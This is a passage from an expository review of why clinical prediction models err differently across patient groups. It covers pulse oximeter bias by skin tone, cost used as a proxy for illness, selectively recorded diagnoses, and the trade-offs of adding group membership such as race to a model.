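If the rankings really are about equally good, the kind of conditional shift in the 90/60 example is less likely, because it would make the two groups' AUROCs very different. But conditional shift can also move all of a group's scores up or down without changing their order, as with the blood test that reads ten units lower in one group. A difference in prevalence can do the same if the model can recognise the group from the image, as networks often can with chest X-rays. Lotfinia and colleagues did not check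 whether patients with the same score had the finding equally often in each group, and they do not claim to have identified the cause.

Lotfinia and colleagues advise checking the threshold before retraining a model, and their results support this. They did not test whether separate thresholds would help. Their study also shows a problem with older work on medical images, which often counts several images of one patient as independent. This can make chance differences between groups look statistically significant. When they assigned race to patients at random and counted images this way, 52 percent of the tests for false positive rates had a p-value below 0.05. Counting patients instead reduced this to 5 percent.

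Bissoto and colleagues' study of enlarged hearts seems at first to contradict the earlier findings, because the model's ability to rank patients differed between groups, as did its error rates. Their algorithm sorted the X-rays into 15 groups, where the share of patients with an enlarged heart ranged from 8 to 61 percent. Sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across the groups, and AUROC from 0.67 to 0.89. They point out that neither measure depends directly on prevalence, so prevalence alone can't explain the differences.

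That argument is sound, but some of the spread arises because the algorithm groups images by the model's own predictions as well as by their content. One group consisted mainly of images the model had scored highly. The model flagged nearly everyone in it, which gave a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.02. This was also the only group whose AUROC differed significantly from that of the other patients. A model will rank patients less well when most of their scores are similar.

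For race, the results of Bissoto and colleagues resemble those of Lotfinia and colleagues. The AUROC was 0.85 for White patients and 0.86 for both Black and Asian patients, while sensitivity was 0.43 for White patients, 0.60 for Black patients and 0.48 for Asian patients. Black patients had the highest sensitivity and the lowest specificity, so the model gave them higher scores overall. In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, which used X-rays from the same Stanford collection, Black patients had the lowest false positive rate in 68 of the 117 models. The direction of the shift therefore probably depends on which finding the model predicts, and a single label such as "underdiagnosis" would not fit both results.

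The groups the algorithm found mostly reflected how the hospital had taken the X-ray, such as the angle, or whether tubes and pacemakers were present. Patient characteristics mattered less, and for several groups the records did not fully explain what the images had in common. Conditional shift is also hard to define for such groups, because the algorithm puts similar images with similar scores in the same group. This leaves few patients with the same features in different groups, so their risks are hard to compare.

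## Checking recorded features and outcomes against better measurements

The record studies compared predictions with the outcomes that hospitals had recorded. If errors in the record differ between groups, they can create conditional shift even when the disease develops the same way in everyone. A device may read too high in one group, or the recorded outcome may be a stand-in such as cost. Doctors may also test one group less often or treat it more, so fewer of its cases appear in the data. Finding such errors requires information from outside the record, such as a more accurate measurement of the same patients.

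### A device that reads higher on darker skin

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines light through it to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that carries oxygen. Skin pigment affects the reading. A blood sample from an artery gives a far more accurate value.

$$\text{oxygen in the blood} \to \text{oximeter reading} \leftarrow \text{skin tone}$$

At the University of Michigan Hospital in 2020, some patients on extra oxygen had occult hypoxaemia: a reassuring pulse oximeter reading of 92 to 96 percent, but a true saturation below 88 percent when measured in arterial blood. This occurred in 11.7 percent of readings in that range for Black patients (88 of 749) and 3.6 percent for White patients (99 of 2,778). In intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0 and 6.2 percent.

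The difference between groups in how often patients with the same pulse oximeter reading have low oxygen saturation is conditional shift, but it could arise solely because low saturation is more common in one group. Doctors also choose who gets an arterial sample, and may choose differently by group. A better test of the oximeter compares its readings between groups at the same true saturation.

Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, compared readings from five fingertip devices with oxygen saturation measured in arterial blood. England's health service had given these devices to COVID patients for use at home. The researchers collected 11,018 paired measurements from 903 patients in intensive care, and measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer instead of relying on race. At the same true saturation, readings averaged 0.6 to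 1.5 percentage points higher for a typical dark skin tone than for a typical light one, depending on the device.

These small differences had a large effect on sensitivity. English guidance told patients at home to seek help at a reading of 94 percent or less. When true saturation was 92 percent or less, the devices read above 94 percent in 7.6 to 62.2 percent of cases for people with dark skin and 1.2 to 26.9 percent for people with light skin. False alarms were less common for people with dark skin.

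A small bias can matter a lot when many readings lie close to a threshold, because even a small shift moves a large share of them across it. As a made-up example, suppose that at a true saturation of 92 percent, readings for light skin follow a normal distribution with a mean of 92.5 and a standard deviation of 2. About 23 percent of them exceed the threshold of 94. If the mean for dark skin is 1.5 points higher, 50 percent of the readings for dark skin exceed it.

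The patients in this study were on ventilators, and poor circulation in the fingers can worsen the bias, so the gaps may be smaller in patients at home. Martin and colleagues also found that the usual measure of oximeter accuracy, which combines bias and random error, hardly reflected the differences by skin tone. *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, proposes testing devices on a wider range of skin tones. But Martin and colleagues say it would still allow a 1.5-point difference across a range of skin tones slightly wider than the one they compared.

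Differences in average error explain only part of the gap in pulse oximeter accuracy between Black and White patients. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* uses published error data in which oximeters overestimated saturation by an average of 1.16 points in Black patients and 0.44 points in White patients, with standard deviations of 4.48 and 3.80. If the errors are normally distributed, 14 percent of Black patients and 7 percent of White patients with a reading of 94 percent have a true saturation below 88 percent. Removing the difference in average error would lower the figure for Black patients only to about 11 percent. The rest of the gap, about half, comes from the wider spread of errors in Black patients. A model that uses each patient's group could assign the correct risks of 14 and 7 percent, but it could not identify which patients had low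 saturation.

A pooled model might correct some of the bias by inferring race. In *Bias in vital signs?*, models predicted patients' ethnicity from heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation with an AUROC of 0.72 when saturation was measured by an oximeter and 0.60 when it was measured from an arterial line. The oximeter's error therefore contains some information about the patient's group, but far too little to identify it reliably.

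It is less clear how much this error harms patients or adds to prediction models' error gaps. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* linked hidden low oxygen to death and later organ dysfunction in 87,971 patients, which suggests that the same reading could correspond to different risks of death in different groups. But a systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, found too little evidence for firm conclusions about unequal clinical consequences.

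### Family history that patients may not know

Other features depend on what patients know and what doctors ask.

$$\text{cancer in relatives} \to \text{recorded family history} \leftarrow \text{knowledge and questions}$$

In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied colorectal cancer in 77,836 people from the Southern Community Cohort Study, which also supplied the lung screening data. Black participants were slightly more likely to develop colorectal cancer over ten years (1.5 percent versus 1.3 percent), but they were less likely to report a family history of it (5.9 percent versus 8.4 percent) and more likely not to know whether they had one (7.2 percent versus 4.4 percent).

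After adjustment for age, a reported family history was associated with 1.74 times the odds of cancer among White participants (95 percent interval 1.25 to 2.38) and 0.98 times the odds among Black participants (0.72 to 1.29). A fuller regression that included an interaction between race and family history gave odds ratios of 1.80 and 1.02. The interaction was significant (p = 0.010), which is evidence against prevalence and case mix being the only causes of the unequal model errors.

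Zink and colleagues attribute much of the difference to family histories that went unreported more often among Black participants. This is plausible as a contributor, but missed reports alone have a surprisingly weak effect. Suppose that a family history truly multiplies the risk by $R$ in both groups, and that a share $u$ of people without a recorded history actually have one. Everyone with a recorded history still has the higher risk, so the ratio in the data is

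$$\frac{R}{1+u(R-1)}.$$

With $R=1.80$ and $u=0.05$, the ratio falls only to 1.73. It would fall to 1.02 only if about 96 percent of the Black participants without a recorded history actually had one. Even at the upper end of the interval for the interaction, the share would be almost a fifth. False reports, such as a relative's cancer of another organ, weaken the association much faster. If half the recorded histories were false, the ratio would be about 1.4. Zink and colleagues got similar results when they coded the "don't know" answers in other ways. However, they did not check the answers against relatives' medical records, so the evidence for conditional shift is better than the evidence for its cause.

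The pooled model underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. Adding race and its interaction with family history improved calibration in both groups. Black participants then made up 74.4 percent of the half with the highest predicted risk, up from 66.1 percent. AUROC among Black participants barely changed, rising from 0.608 to 0.611.

Most of these changes probably had little to do with family history. About 94 percent of the Black participants had no recorded history, and for them race affected the model only by multiplying the odds by 1.38. If 5 percent of them had an unrecorded history, that would explain an increase of only about 4 percent. Zink and colleagues suggest unequal screening, access to care and environmental factors as other causes.

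### Cost as a stand-in for illness

An error in the outcome is harder to correct than one in a feature because the model learns to predict the outcome. In a well-known example, US health systems selected patients with complex needs for extra help using a commercial algorithm that predicted the cost of care.

$$\text{illness} \to \text{cost of care} \leftarrow \text{access to care}$$

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Black patients had worse access to care, so less money was spent on their illnesses. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that the sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, and that among those with very high scores, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic illnesses than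 White patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The score was approximately calibrated for cost in both groups, so an audit against cost would have found little wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues could see the problem only because they also had data on illness. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on an algorithm that predicted a combination of cost and health and reduced the bias by 86 percent on one measure.

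In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) returned to this case using synthetic data that the original researchers had released. The data contain 48,784 patient-years, 11 percent from Black patients. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues converted the commercial score into a prediction of how many active chronic conditions a patient had. The average prediction was almost exactly right (1.35 conditions against 1.36), but the score underestimated the number of conditions by 0.65 more for Black patients than for White patients (95 percent interval 0.47 to 0.82).

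To locate the errors, the researchers used a machine learning method to sort patients into "pockets" with similar features, giving more weight to features that predict illness. In a pocket of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, the score was too low by 0.78 conditions on average. This pocket contained 49 percent of the Black patient-years and 33 percent of the White ones, so case mix contributed to the gap. But within the pocket, the score underestimated the number of conditions by 0.61 more for Black patients than for White patients, which case mix at the level of pockets cannot explain.

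Modenesi and colleagues then trained two regressions on the same features, one to predict cost and the other to predict the number of conditions. The Black-White gap fell from about 0.60 conditions with the cost label to 0.13 with the health label, a reduction of 0.47 (95 percent interval 0.35 to 0.58), or nearly four-fifths. With the health label, no pocket still had a statistically significant gap. The cost model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, a gap that did not appear in the health model's predictions.

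This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the gap in the released data, because the two regressions differed only in their label. But the data are synthetic, so the exact figures may not hold for the original patients. A count of recorded conditions is also an imperfect measure of illness, because people with poor access to care get fewer diagnoses. If the Black patients here were underdiagnosed for this reason, the remaining gap in actual illness could be larger than 0.13, and the audit could not detect the difference.

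A group-aware model would not have solved the problem. Suppose care for equally ill patients costs $8,000 a year in one group and $6,000 in the other. A pooled model trained on equal numbers of patients from each group predicts $7,000 for both. A group-aware model predicts each group's cost correctly, so it ranks patients in the second group as less in need of help.

### Diagnoses recorded only for tested patients

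Some diagnoses enter the record only if a doctor orders a test.

$$\text{disease} \to \text{recorded diagnosis} \leftarrow \text{decision to test} \leftarrow \text{symptoms and earlier results}$$

If the records treat untested patients as healthy, the group with fewer tests appears to have a lower risk. In the North Carolina depression data, 57 percent of Hispanic women and 68 percent of all women were screened. If only screening could reveal depression, and it reached women with and without depression equally often, a true rate of 20 percent in both groups would appear in the records as 11.4 percent for Hispanic women and 13.6 percent for all women.

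Researchers can instead leave untested patients out of the training data, but this creates a different problem. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied this problem in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, using acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Some forms of the disease show clearly on an electrocardiogram (ECG), while others can occur with a normal one. Doctors confirm the disease by threading a catheter into the heart's arteries, which they do only for selected patients.

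A patient with a normal ECG usually gets this test because something else worries the doctor, such as severe chest pain or an abnormal blood test. Normal ECGs among tested patients therefore come disproportionately from people with a form of the disease that the ECG can't detect. Let $\pi$ be the share of all patients with such a form, whatever their ECG looks like. Let $a(x)$ be the probability of testing for patients with ECG $x$ who have it, and $b(x)$ the probability for those who do not. Bayes' rule gives the odds among tested patients as

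$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{a(x)}{b(x)}.$$

In the most selective version of Schubert and colleagues' simulation, doctors test 81.5 percent of patients with the hidden form and a normal ECG, and 13.5 percent of those with a normal ECG but not the hidden form. With a clearly abnormal ECG, they test 90 percent either way. If 10 percent of all patients have the hidden form, the total risks of disease are:

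| | Normal ECG | Clearly abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 14.5% | 41.5% |
| Tested patients | 43% | 41.5% |
| Untested patients | 7% | 41.5% |

A model that perfectly learned the risks among tested patients would predict a slightly higher risk for patients with a normal ECG than for those with an abnormal one. If doctors followed this testing policy in one patient group and tested at random in another, the recorded risk with a normal ECG would be 43 percent in the first group and 14.5 percent in the second, although the true risk is the same in both.

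Schubert and colleagues found a similar reversal in real patients. They trained three ECG models to predict who would need a stent or bypass surgery, using data from patients who had the catheter test at a US hospital. The models' AUROCs were 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients. Untested patients had no such outcome to check, so the researchers used death and other serious heart events within 30 days. The AUROCs for these patients were 0.381 to 0.478, worse than chance.

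The change of outcome may explain part of the drop, but probably not all. Models trained in a Chinese hospital to recognise three types of heart attack had AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709 for the same events in the same untested patients. A model trained there on unstable angina, which often doesn't show on an ECG, had an AUROC of 0.310. The event rate was 34.3 percent in the tenth of patients it scored lowest and 5.7 percent in the tenth it scored highest.

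The angina result has another possible explanation. About 23 percent of the ECGs without unstable angina in the Chinese training data came from patients with heart attacks. A model could separate angina from these cases by giving low scores to ECGs that suggest a heart attack, which would reverse the ranking even without selective testing. The study compared tested with untested patients, not demographic groups, so it shows how selective testing can distort a relationship but not how often this creates gaps between groups.

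Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, point out that selective testing can create an apparent conditional shift. Their method for evaluating models under such selection gives more weight to tested patients whose features made a test unlikely. It assumes that among patients with the same recorded features, tested and untested patients have the same risk, which the available data cannot confirm. In Schubert and colleagues' simulation, this assumption is false because doctors act on symptoms that are not among the model's inputs. Weighting by the ECG alone did not prevent the reversal, but weighting by the true testing probabilities, which also accounted for symptoms, restored a useful ranking.

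### Treatment that prevents the outcome

Treatment can also create conditional shift in the records if doctors treat one group more than another.

$$\text{predicted risk} \to \text{treatment} \to \text{recorded outcome} \leftarrow \text{illness}$$

Suppose patients with certain features have a 30 percent risk of dying without treatment in either of two groups, and treatment halves the risk. If doctors treat 80 percent of these patients in the first group and 20 percent in the second, the recorded death rates are 18 and 27 percent. A model that correctly predicts the untreated risk appears to overestimate it by 12 points in the first group and 3 in the second. A model trained on these records with group as an input would give the first group lower scores. If doctors then used the scores to decide whom to treat, they might withdraw the treatment that had kept that group's death rate down.

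*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* therefore estimates each patient's outcome without treatment before it looks for miscalibration. Let $D$ be 1 for treated patients and 0 for others. One model, $\hat\mu_0(Z)$, predicts the untreated outcome from the patient's characteristics $Z$, and another, $\hat\pi(Z)$, predicts the probability of treatment. A standard way to combine them is

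$$\hat Y^0 = \hat\mu_0(Z) + \frac{1-D}{1-\hat\pi(Z)}\bigl(Y-\hat\mu_0(Z)\bigr).$$

In the well-treated group, one patient in five is untreated, so each untreated patient counts five times in the correction. If the outcome model predicts a 20 percent risk of death but 30 percent of untreated patients die, the correction adds 10 points on average, which gives the right estimate of 30 percent. The estimate is also right if the treatment probabilities are wrong but the outcome model is correct, so statisticians call it doubly robust. The method then compares $\hat Y^0$ with the predictions and searches for groups where the two differ.

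Both models can be wrong if doctors treat patients for reasons missing from the record. If they treat the patients who look sickest, the untreated patients are healthier than their records suggest, and the method underestimates the risk without treatment. The method also needs some untreated patients of every kind. The framework's example with real data largely avoids these problems because it uses 30,510 heart attack patients from a trial that assigned treatment at random. But all of them received one of two clot-dissolving drugs, so the analysis estimates deaths under the older drug, streptokinase, instead of deaths without treatment. Applying the method to ordinary hospital records would require much stronger assumptions.

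### How a closer fit can copy the error

As the experiment with mislabelled chest X-rays suggested, a model that can tell groups apart may learn one group's recording errors in full. Suppose that patients with the same features have a 20 percent risk in two equally large groups, but that doctors diagnose only 60 percent of the cases in the second group. The recorded risks are 20 and 12 percent. The excess Brier scores in the second group are:

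| | Prediction, first group | Prediction, second group | Excess error against the records | Excess error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 16% | 16% | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| Group-aware model | 20% | 12% | 0 | 0.0064 |

The group-aware model is perfectly calibrated to the records in both groups, but in the second group its excess error relative to the truth is four times that of the pooled model. At a threshold of 15 percent, the pooled model flags these patients in both groups, while the group-aware model flags them only in the first.

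More data from the same records would not reveal the mistake, because true risks of 20 and 12 percent would produce the same records. An interaction test, a comparison of log loss on held-out patients and a decomposition of the error gap would all give the same results in both cases. Modenesi and colleagues make the same point about their own audit, which worked only because the data included a better outcome measure than cost.

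### When a group-specific correction is justified

The case for fitting groups separately is much stronger when a feature is recorded inaccurately but the outcome is accurate. The model then predicts a true outcome from the recorded feature, and the same recorded value corresponds to a different actual risk in each group. An oximeter reading of 94 percent is an example if the outcome is measured from arterial samples. Family history is another, because Zink and colleagues identified cancers from registries and death records as well as surveys, and their main result held under other definitions of the outcome. They warn that adding race may not help a model trained on a biased label.

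Even then, the correction should be made as close to the source of the error as possible. Race is only a rough guide to skin tone, so a correction for race would be wrong for many individual patients. The bias also differed between the five oximeters, so a correction learned on one device could fail on another. A more accurate oximeter would avoid both problems, and could reduce the scatter that no adjustment of the predictions can remove.

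A hospital that wants to use a group-aware model therefore needs to check its recorded outcomes against another source. It could test a random sample of patients whom doctors would not normally test, link its records to a cancer or death registry, or have clinicians review a sample of cases from each group. If the gap between recorded and true outcomes differs by group, the hospital should correct the recorded outcomes before training the model to learn separate risks for each group.

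## Trials of models that use group membership

If the same features indicate different risks in different groups, one remedy is to use each patient's group membership in the model. Developers can do this in several ways, which differ in how much of the model the groups share.

The simplest way to use group membership is to add it as one more input. In a logistic regression, this lets only the intercept differ between groups, so it can correct for a difference in prevalence but not for a difference in slopes. Interaction terms let the slopes of chosen features differ too, and fitting a separate model for each group lets all the slopes differ. Neural networks and decision trees that take group membership as an input can learn interactions without explicit terms if they have enough patients from each group.

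Partial sharing is a middle option between one pooled model and a separate model for each group. One form is transfer learning, which performed best for the minority group in most of Kumar and Cui's simulations. Another is the repair that SHIFT suggests, which changes a model only for one group and a few variables.

### Misfit against small samples

The choice between these options is mostly a trade-off between misfit and variance. Suppose some features carry a 10 percent risk in the majority and a 12 percent risk in a minority that makes up a tenth of the patients. A pooled model returns 10.2 percent, which is 1.8 points too low for the minority and adds 0.000324 to its Brier score. A separate model has no misfit, but it has to estimate the 12 percent from the $n$ minority patients who have these features. Its expected squared error is

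$$\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{n} = \frac{0.1056}{n}.$$

The two errors are equal at about 325 patients, if we ignore the pooled model's sampling error. With fewer patients, the pooled model is better for the minority even though its prediction is biased. If the minority's risk were 30 percent instead of 12, seven patients would be enough for the separate model to be better. Conditional shift therefore justifies a separate model only if the shift is large enough given the number of patients available.

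A weighted average of the two predictions can do better than either. If $M$ is the squared misfit of the pooled model and $V$ the variance of the separate one, the best weight on the separate model is $M/(M+V)$, and the remaining error is $MV/(M+V)$. For risks of 10 and 12 percent, the minority's excess Brier scores, in hundred-thousandths, are:

| Minority patients with these features | Pooled model | Separate model | Best average of the two |
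|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32 | 211 | 28 |
| 300 | 32 | 35 | 17 |
| 2,000 | 32 | 5 | 5 |

Sharing helps most in the middle row, where neither model is clearly better. In practice, developers don't know the true risks, so they have to choose the weight by testing different values on held-out patients.

Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, worked out an early version of this theory. They start from an extreme case in which one feature predicts the outcome perfectly in both groups, but a high value means a positive outcome in one group and a negative outcome in the other. Adding group membership to a linear classifier doesn't solve this, because the classifier still has only one slope for the feature and so cannot be right more than half the time in both groups at once. A separate classifier for each group would make no errors.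 For linear regression, they prove that sharing one model can raise the average squared error by 0.25 in the worst case, which is the difference between perfect predictions and a prediction of 50 percent for everyone.

To deal with small groups, they train each group's model on everyone but count each person from outside the group as only a fraction $\theta$ of a person. A $\theta$ of 1 gives a pooled model and a $\theta$ of 0 a separate one. In their analysis, ignoring the other groups becomes the best choice once the group has at least

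$$n_k \ge \frac{2}{\Delta^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{C}|}{\delta}$$

members. Here $|\mathcal{C}|$ is the number of candidate models, $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails, and $\Delta$ limits how much the groups can disagree about how much better one candidate is than another. With 1,000 candidates and a $\delta$ of 5 percent, a group needs about 530 members if $\Delta$ is 0.2 and about 2,100 if it is 0.1. Halving the difference between the groups quadruples the number of people who would justify a separate model.

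Dwork and colleagues tested the method on about 45 public datasets, which they did not select for medical content. They used an arbitrary yes-or-no variable as the sensitive one. The method reduced the error on many datasets and increased it on far fewer. However, separate models trained only on their own group's data did significantly worse on a number of datasets than a single model that took the group as an input.

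### A joint model for small groups

The Joint Fairness Model applies partial sharing to logistic regression. Do, Nandi and colleagues (2021), in *A Joint Fairness Model with Applications to Risk Predictions for Under-represented Populations*, give each group $k$ its own coefficients $\beta_k$ and estimate them all together by minimising

$$-\sum_k \frac{1}{n_k}\,\ell_k(\beta_k) \;+\; \lambda\sum_{j<k}\lVert \beta_j-\beta_k\rVert_1 \;+\; \text{two further penalties}.$$

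Dividing each group's log-likelihood $\ell_k$ by $n_k$ gives small groups the same weight as large ones. The next term adds up the absolute differences between the groups' coefficients. It tends to set small differences to exactly zero, so the groups share a coefficient unless there is good evidence for separate ones. The remaining penalties favour models with few features and reduce the differences between the groups' error rates.

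In the simulations, the majority had 500 people and the minority between 50 and 300, with 100 features. The joint model had a higher AUROC for the minority than separate models, a single model, or a single model with a fairness penalty. Its advantage was largest when the minority was smallest. When the groups shared few relationships between features and outcomes, the joint model did about as well as separate models. As the minority grew, both single models' AUROC for the majority fell, because each used one set of slopes for both groups.

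Do and colleagues then predicted deaths among 11,594 COVID-19 patients in New York, 1,242 of whom died. They divided the patients by age and used 82 features from before the infection. The AUROCs, averaged over ten random splits of the data, were:

| | Age 50–64 | Age 65–74 | Age 75–84 | Age 85 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,905 | 2,946 | 1,814 | 929 |
| Separate models | 0.838 | 0.773 | 0.709 | 0.649 |
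| Single model | 0.855 | 0.786 | 0.735 | 0.659 |
| Single model with fairness penalty | 0.847 | 0.774 | 0.728 | 0.660 |
| Joint model | 0.852 | 0.791 | 0.736 | 0.672 |

Separate models did worse than the single model in every age group, including the largest. The joint model was best in the three older groups, but by small margins. Deaths were harder to predict in the oldest patients than in the youngest, and the joint model narrowed this gap by less than a tenth, from 0.196 to 0.180. Its group-specific slopes may not account for all of that reduction, because the model also penalizes unequal errors.

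In the joint model, slopes appeared to differ between age groups. A higher body mass index was associated with more deaths in patients under 75, but the association weakened and even reversed in the oldest groups. Do and colleagues suggest that extra weight gives older people reserves during a serious infection. A difference in case mix might also explain the pattern. Underweight patients made up 0.6 percent of the youngest group and 5.5 percent of the oldest. If being very thin and being very heavy are both dangerous at any age, a straight line would slope upwards in the youngest group and less steeply, or even downwards, in the oldest.

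The benefit of sharing data across age groups is clearer for dementia. Only 0.6 percent of patients aged 50 to 64 had dementia, too few for a separate model of that group to detect an association with death. The joint model also used data from the older groups and estimated a similar association at every age.

### Groups that do worse with a group-aware model

The best possible group-aware model is at least as accurate in every group as the best pooled model, but this is not guaranteed for real models. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) proposes checking that each group gets predictions at least as accurate as those of a model without group membership, and that no group would get better predictions by reporting a different membership.

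A screening model for sleep apnoea failed the first check. Adding sex and age group to the model, a logistic regression, lowered its overall training error from 20.4 to 19.4 percent. The error fell from 38.1 to 26.8 percent for women under 30, but rose from 19.3 to 21.9 percent for women over 60 and from 23.9 to 26.7 percent for men under 30.

This can happen because the model adds one adjustment for sex and another for age, and the sum may be wrong for a particular combination. In a made-up example from the paper, 25 young men and 25 old women are ill, while 24 young women and 27 old men are healthy. A model without group membership classifies everyone as healthy and makes 50 errors. The best linear model with sex and age makes 24 errors, but it misclassifies all 24 young women, whom the first model classified correctly.

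Suriyakumar and colleagues looked for such harm in six clinical datasets. In four of them, a logistic regression that took group membership as an input had a significantly higher error rate for at least one group. They tested at the 10 percent level with four to six groups per dataset, so some of these findings may be due to chance.

Their results also allow a comparison with separate models. In five of the datasets the groups were combinations of age and sex, and in the dataset based on the SAPS intensive care score they were combinations of age and HIV status. The AUROCs were:

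| Dataset | Patients | Group as an input | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 181 | 0.870 | 0.817 |
| Sleep apnoea | 1,152 | 0.750 | 0.803 |
| Cardiac patients, eICU | 1,341 | 0.768 | 0.762 |
| Cardiac patients, MIMIC | 5,289 | 0.854 | 0.870 |
| SAPS intensive care score | 7,797 | 0.890 | 0.888 |
| Mortality, MIMIC | 25,366 | 0.848 | 0.880 |

Separate models did worst in the smallest dataset, where each had about 36 training patients for 26 features. They clearly helped in the largest, but among the datasets in between, the number of patients poorly predicted whether they would help. An average can also hide worse results for one group. In the SAPS data, separate models raised the error for HIV-positive patients over 30 by 10 percent.

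Adding group membership as an input changed AUROC by no more than 0.007 in any dataset. One likely reason is that the researchers had first balanced outcomes across groups, which left little for separate intercepts to correct. With outcomes balanced, prevalence alone would not explain why separate models did better in some datasets, which suggests that slopes differed between groups. However, fitting a separate logistic regression to each age group can also capture a curved relationship that a single regression would miss, so some of the gain may come from a better fit for everyone.

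Suriyakumar and colleagues also predicted deaths among 2,066 intensive care patients with acute kidney injury. Adding sex and race as inputs lowered the overall error by 1.4 percentage points but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and by 1.9 points for men whose race was neither Black nor White. Men in the latter group would have got more accurate predictions by reporting another race. The model was wrong 55.5 percent of the time for Black women, and a separate model for them would have lowered this by 33 points. These figures are imprecise because there were only about 400 test patients across six groups.

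The suggested remedy is to train all three kinds of model and give each group the one that works best for it. This takes few resources and guards against the worst failures. But a hospital should choose the models using one set of patients and report the results on another, because the best of three noisy scores tends to overstate how well that model performs.

### Adding race to a model of hospital admissions

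The emergency department study in Boston shows that a group-aware model can have almost the same AUROC as a pooled one but very different error rates. Licoppe and colleagues trained two neural networks on 263,347 visits and tested them on another 112,864. Both used age, sex, vital signs, urgency, time and mode of arrival, and the text of the patient's main complaint, but only one used race. So that any difference between them would be due to race, the researchers gave both networks the same starting weights and order of training data, and averaged the predictions over 50 runs.

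Overall AUROC rose from 0.8381 to 0.8388, and accuracy stayed at 76.75 percent. Within the groups, the results were:

| | Sensitivity without race | Sensitivity with race | Specificity without race | Specificity with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.647 | 0.654 | 0.829 | 0.821 |
| Black | 0.535 | 0.432 | 0.886 | 0.929 |
| Hispanic | 0.489 | 0.389 | 0.899 | 0.943 |
| Asian | 0.580 | 0.545 | 0.899 | 0.911 |
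| Other | 0.584 | 0.552 | 0.904 | 0.916 |

The sensitivity gap between White and Black patients doubled from 11 to 22 percentage points. In the test data, the network that used race missed about 735 more admissions of Black patients and 234 more of Hispanic patients.

This happened because adding race modestly shifted predicted risk. The average prediction fell by 3.1 percentage points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients, and rose by 1.9 points for White patients. Such a shift hardly affects AUROC, but lower predictions move patients who were just above the threshold below it. The network flagged about 1,500 fewer Black patients, a drop of about a quarter.

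Whether removing the flags was a mistake depends on the threshold. Licoppe and colleagues do not give theirs, but 50 percent is the usual default. The published figures imply that 49 percent of those 1,500 patients were admitted, as were 43 percent of the roughly 540 Hispanic patients who lost their flag. These are net figures, since some patients may have moved the other way. If a missed admission is as bad as a false alarm, as a 50 percent threshold implies, removing the flags was correct. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points for Black patients and 0.8 points for Hispanic patients. Among White patients, only about 41 percent of the 520 newly flagged were admitted, so the new flags produced more false alarms than correct predictions.

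At this threshold, adding race to the model produced no overall gain and only replaced some errors of one kind with errors of the other. Few doctors would consider a missed admission and a false alarm equally serious. A hospital that is more concerned about missed admissions should use a lower threshold, and the same shift in scores would then change the classification of different patients.

Licoppe and colleagues repeated records from the smaller groups until all five groups were the same size, then retrained both networks. Adding race raised the average prediction for White patients by 1.9 points before balancing and 3.2 points after. It lowered the average prediction for Black patients by 3.1 points before balancing and 1.5 points after. These results fit the theory that a pooled model predicts a weighted average well, because that average moves away from White patients as their share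 of the data falls. The difference between the effects on the two groups barely changed, from 5.0 points to 4.7.

At the same recorded features, the network predicted admission about 5 percentage points more often for White than for Black patients. This is evidence of conditional shift in the records, but a difference in prevalence could explain it, since White patients were admitted more often overall. The evidence that the pooled network misjudged these risks is weaker, because both networks were generally well calibrated in every group.

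Admission is also a doubtful label because it records a decision. Doctors may admit Black and Hispanic patients less readily than White patients with the same needs, and patients may refuse a bed because they cannot take time off work or fear the bill. The data do not show who made the decision. If equally ill patients are admitted at different rates, the network that uses race reproduces the difference more closely than the one that does not. This is an advantage when planning how many beds a hospital will need tonight, but it could perpetuate undertreatment if the network advises doctors on whom to admit. Licoppe and colleagues recommend against including race in models of disease without first evaluating its effect, and suggest that race may be more useful for checking models than for making predictions.

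### The dispute over race as an input

Manski and co-authors have defended including race as an input from the standpoint of the patient's own welfare. They argue that more information cannot make a well-informed decision worse on average, because the doctor could always ignore it. Suppose doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is at least 10 percent. A patient whose true risk is 12 percent would go untreated if a model without race predicted 9 percent. Treating 100 such patients would reach 12 who need treatment and 88 who do not. At this threshold, nine unnecessary treatments cancel the benefit of one necessary treatment, so treating all 100 would bring a net gain equal to the benefit of about 2.2 necessary treatments.

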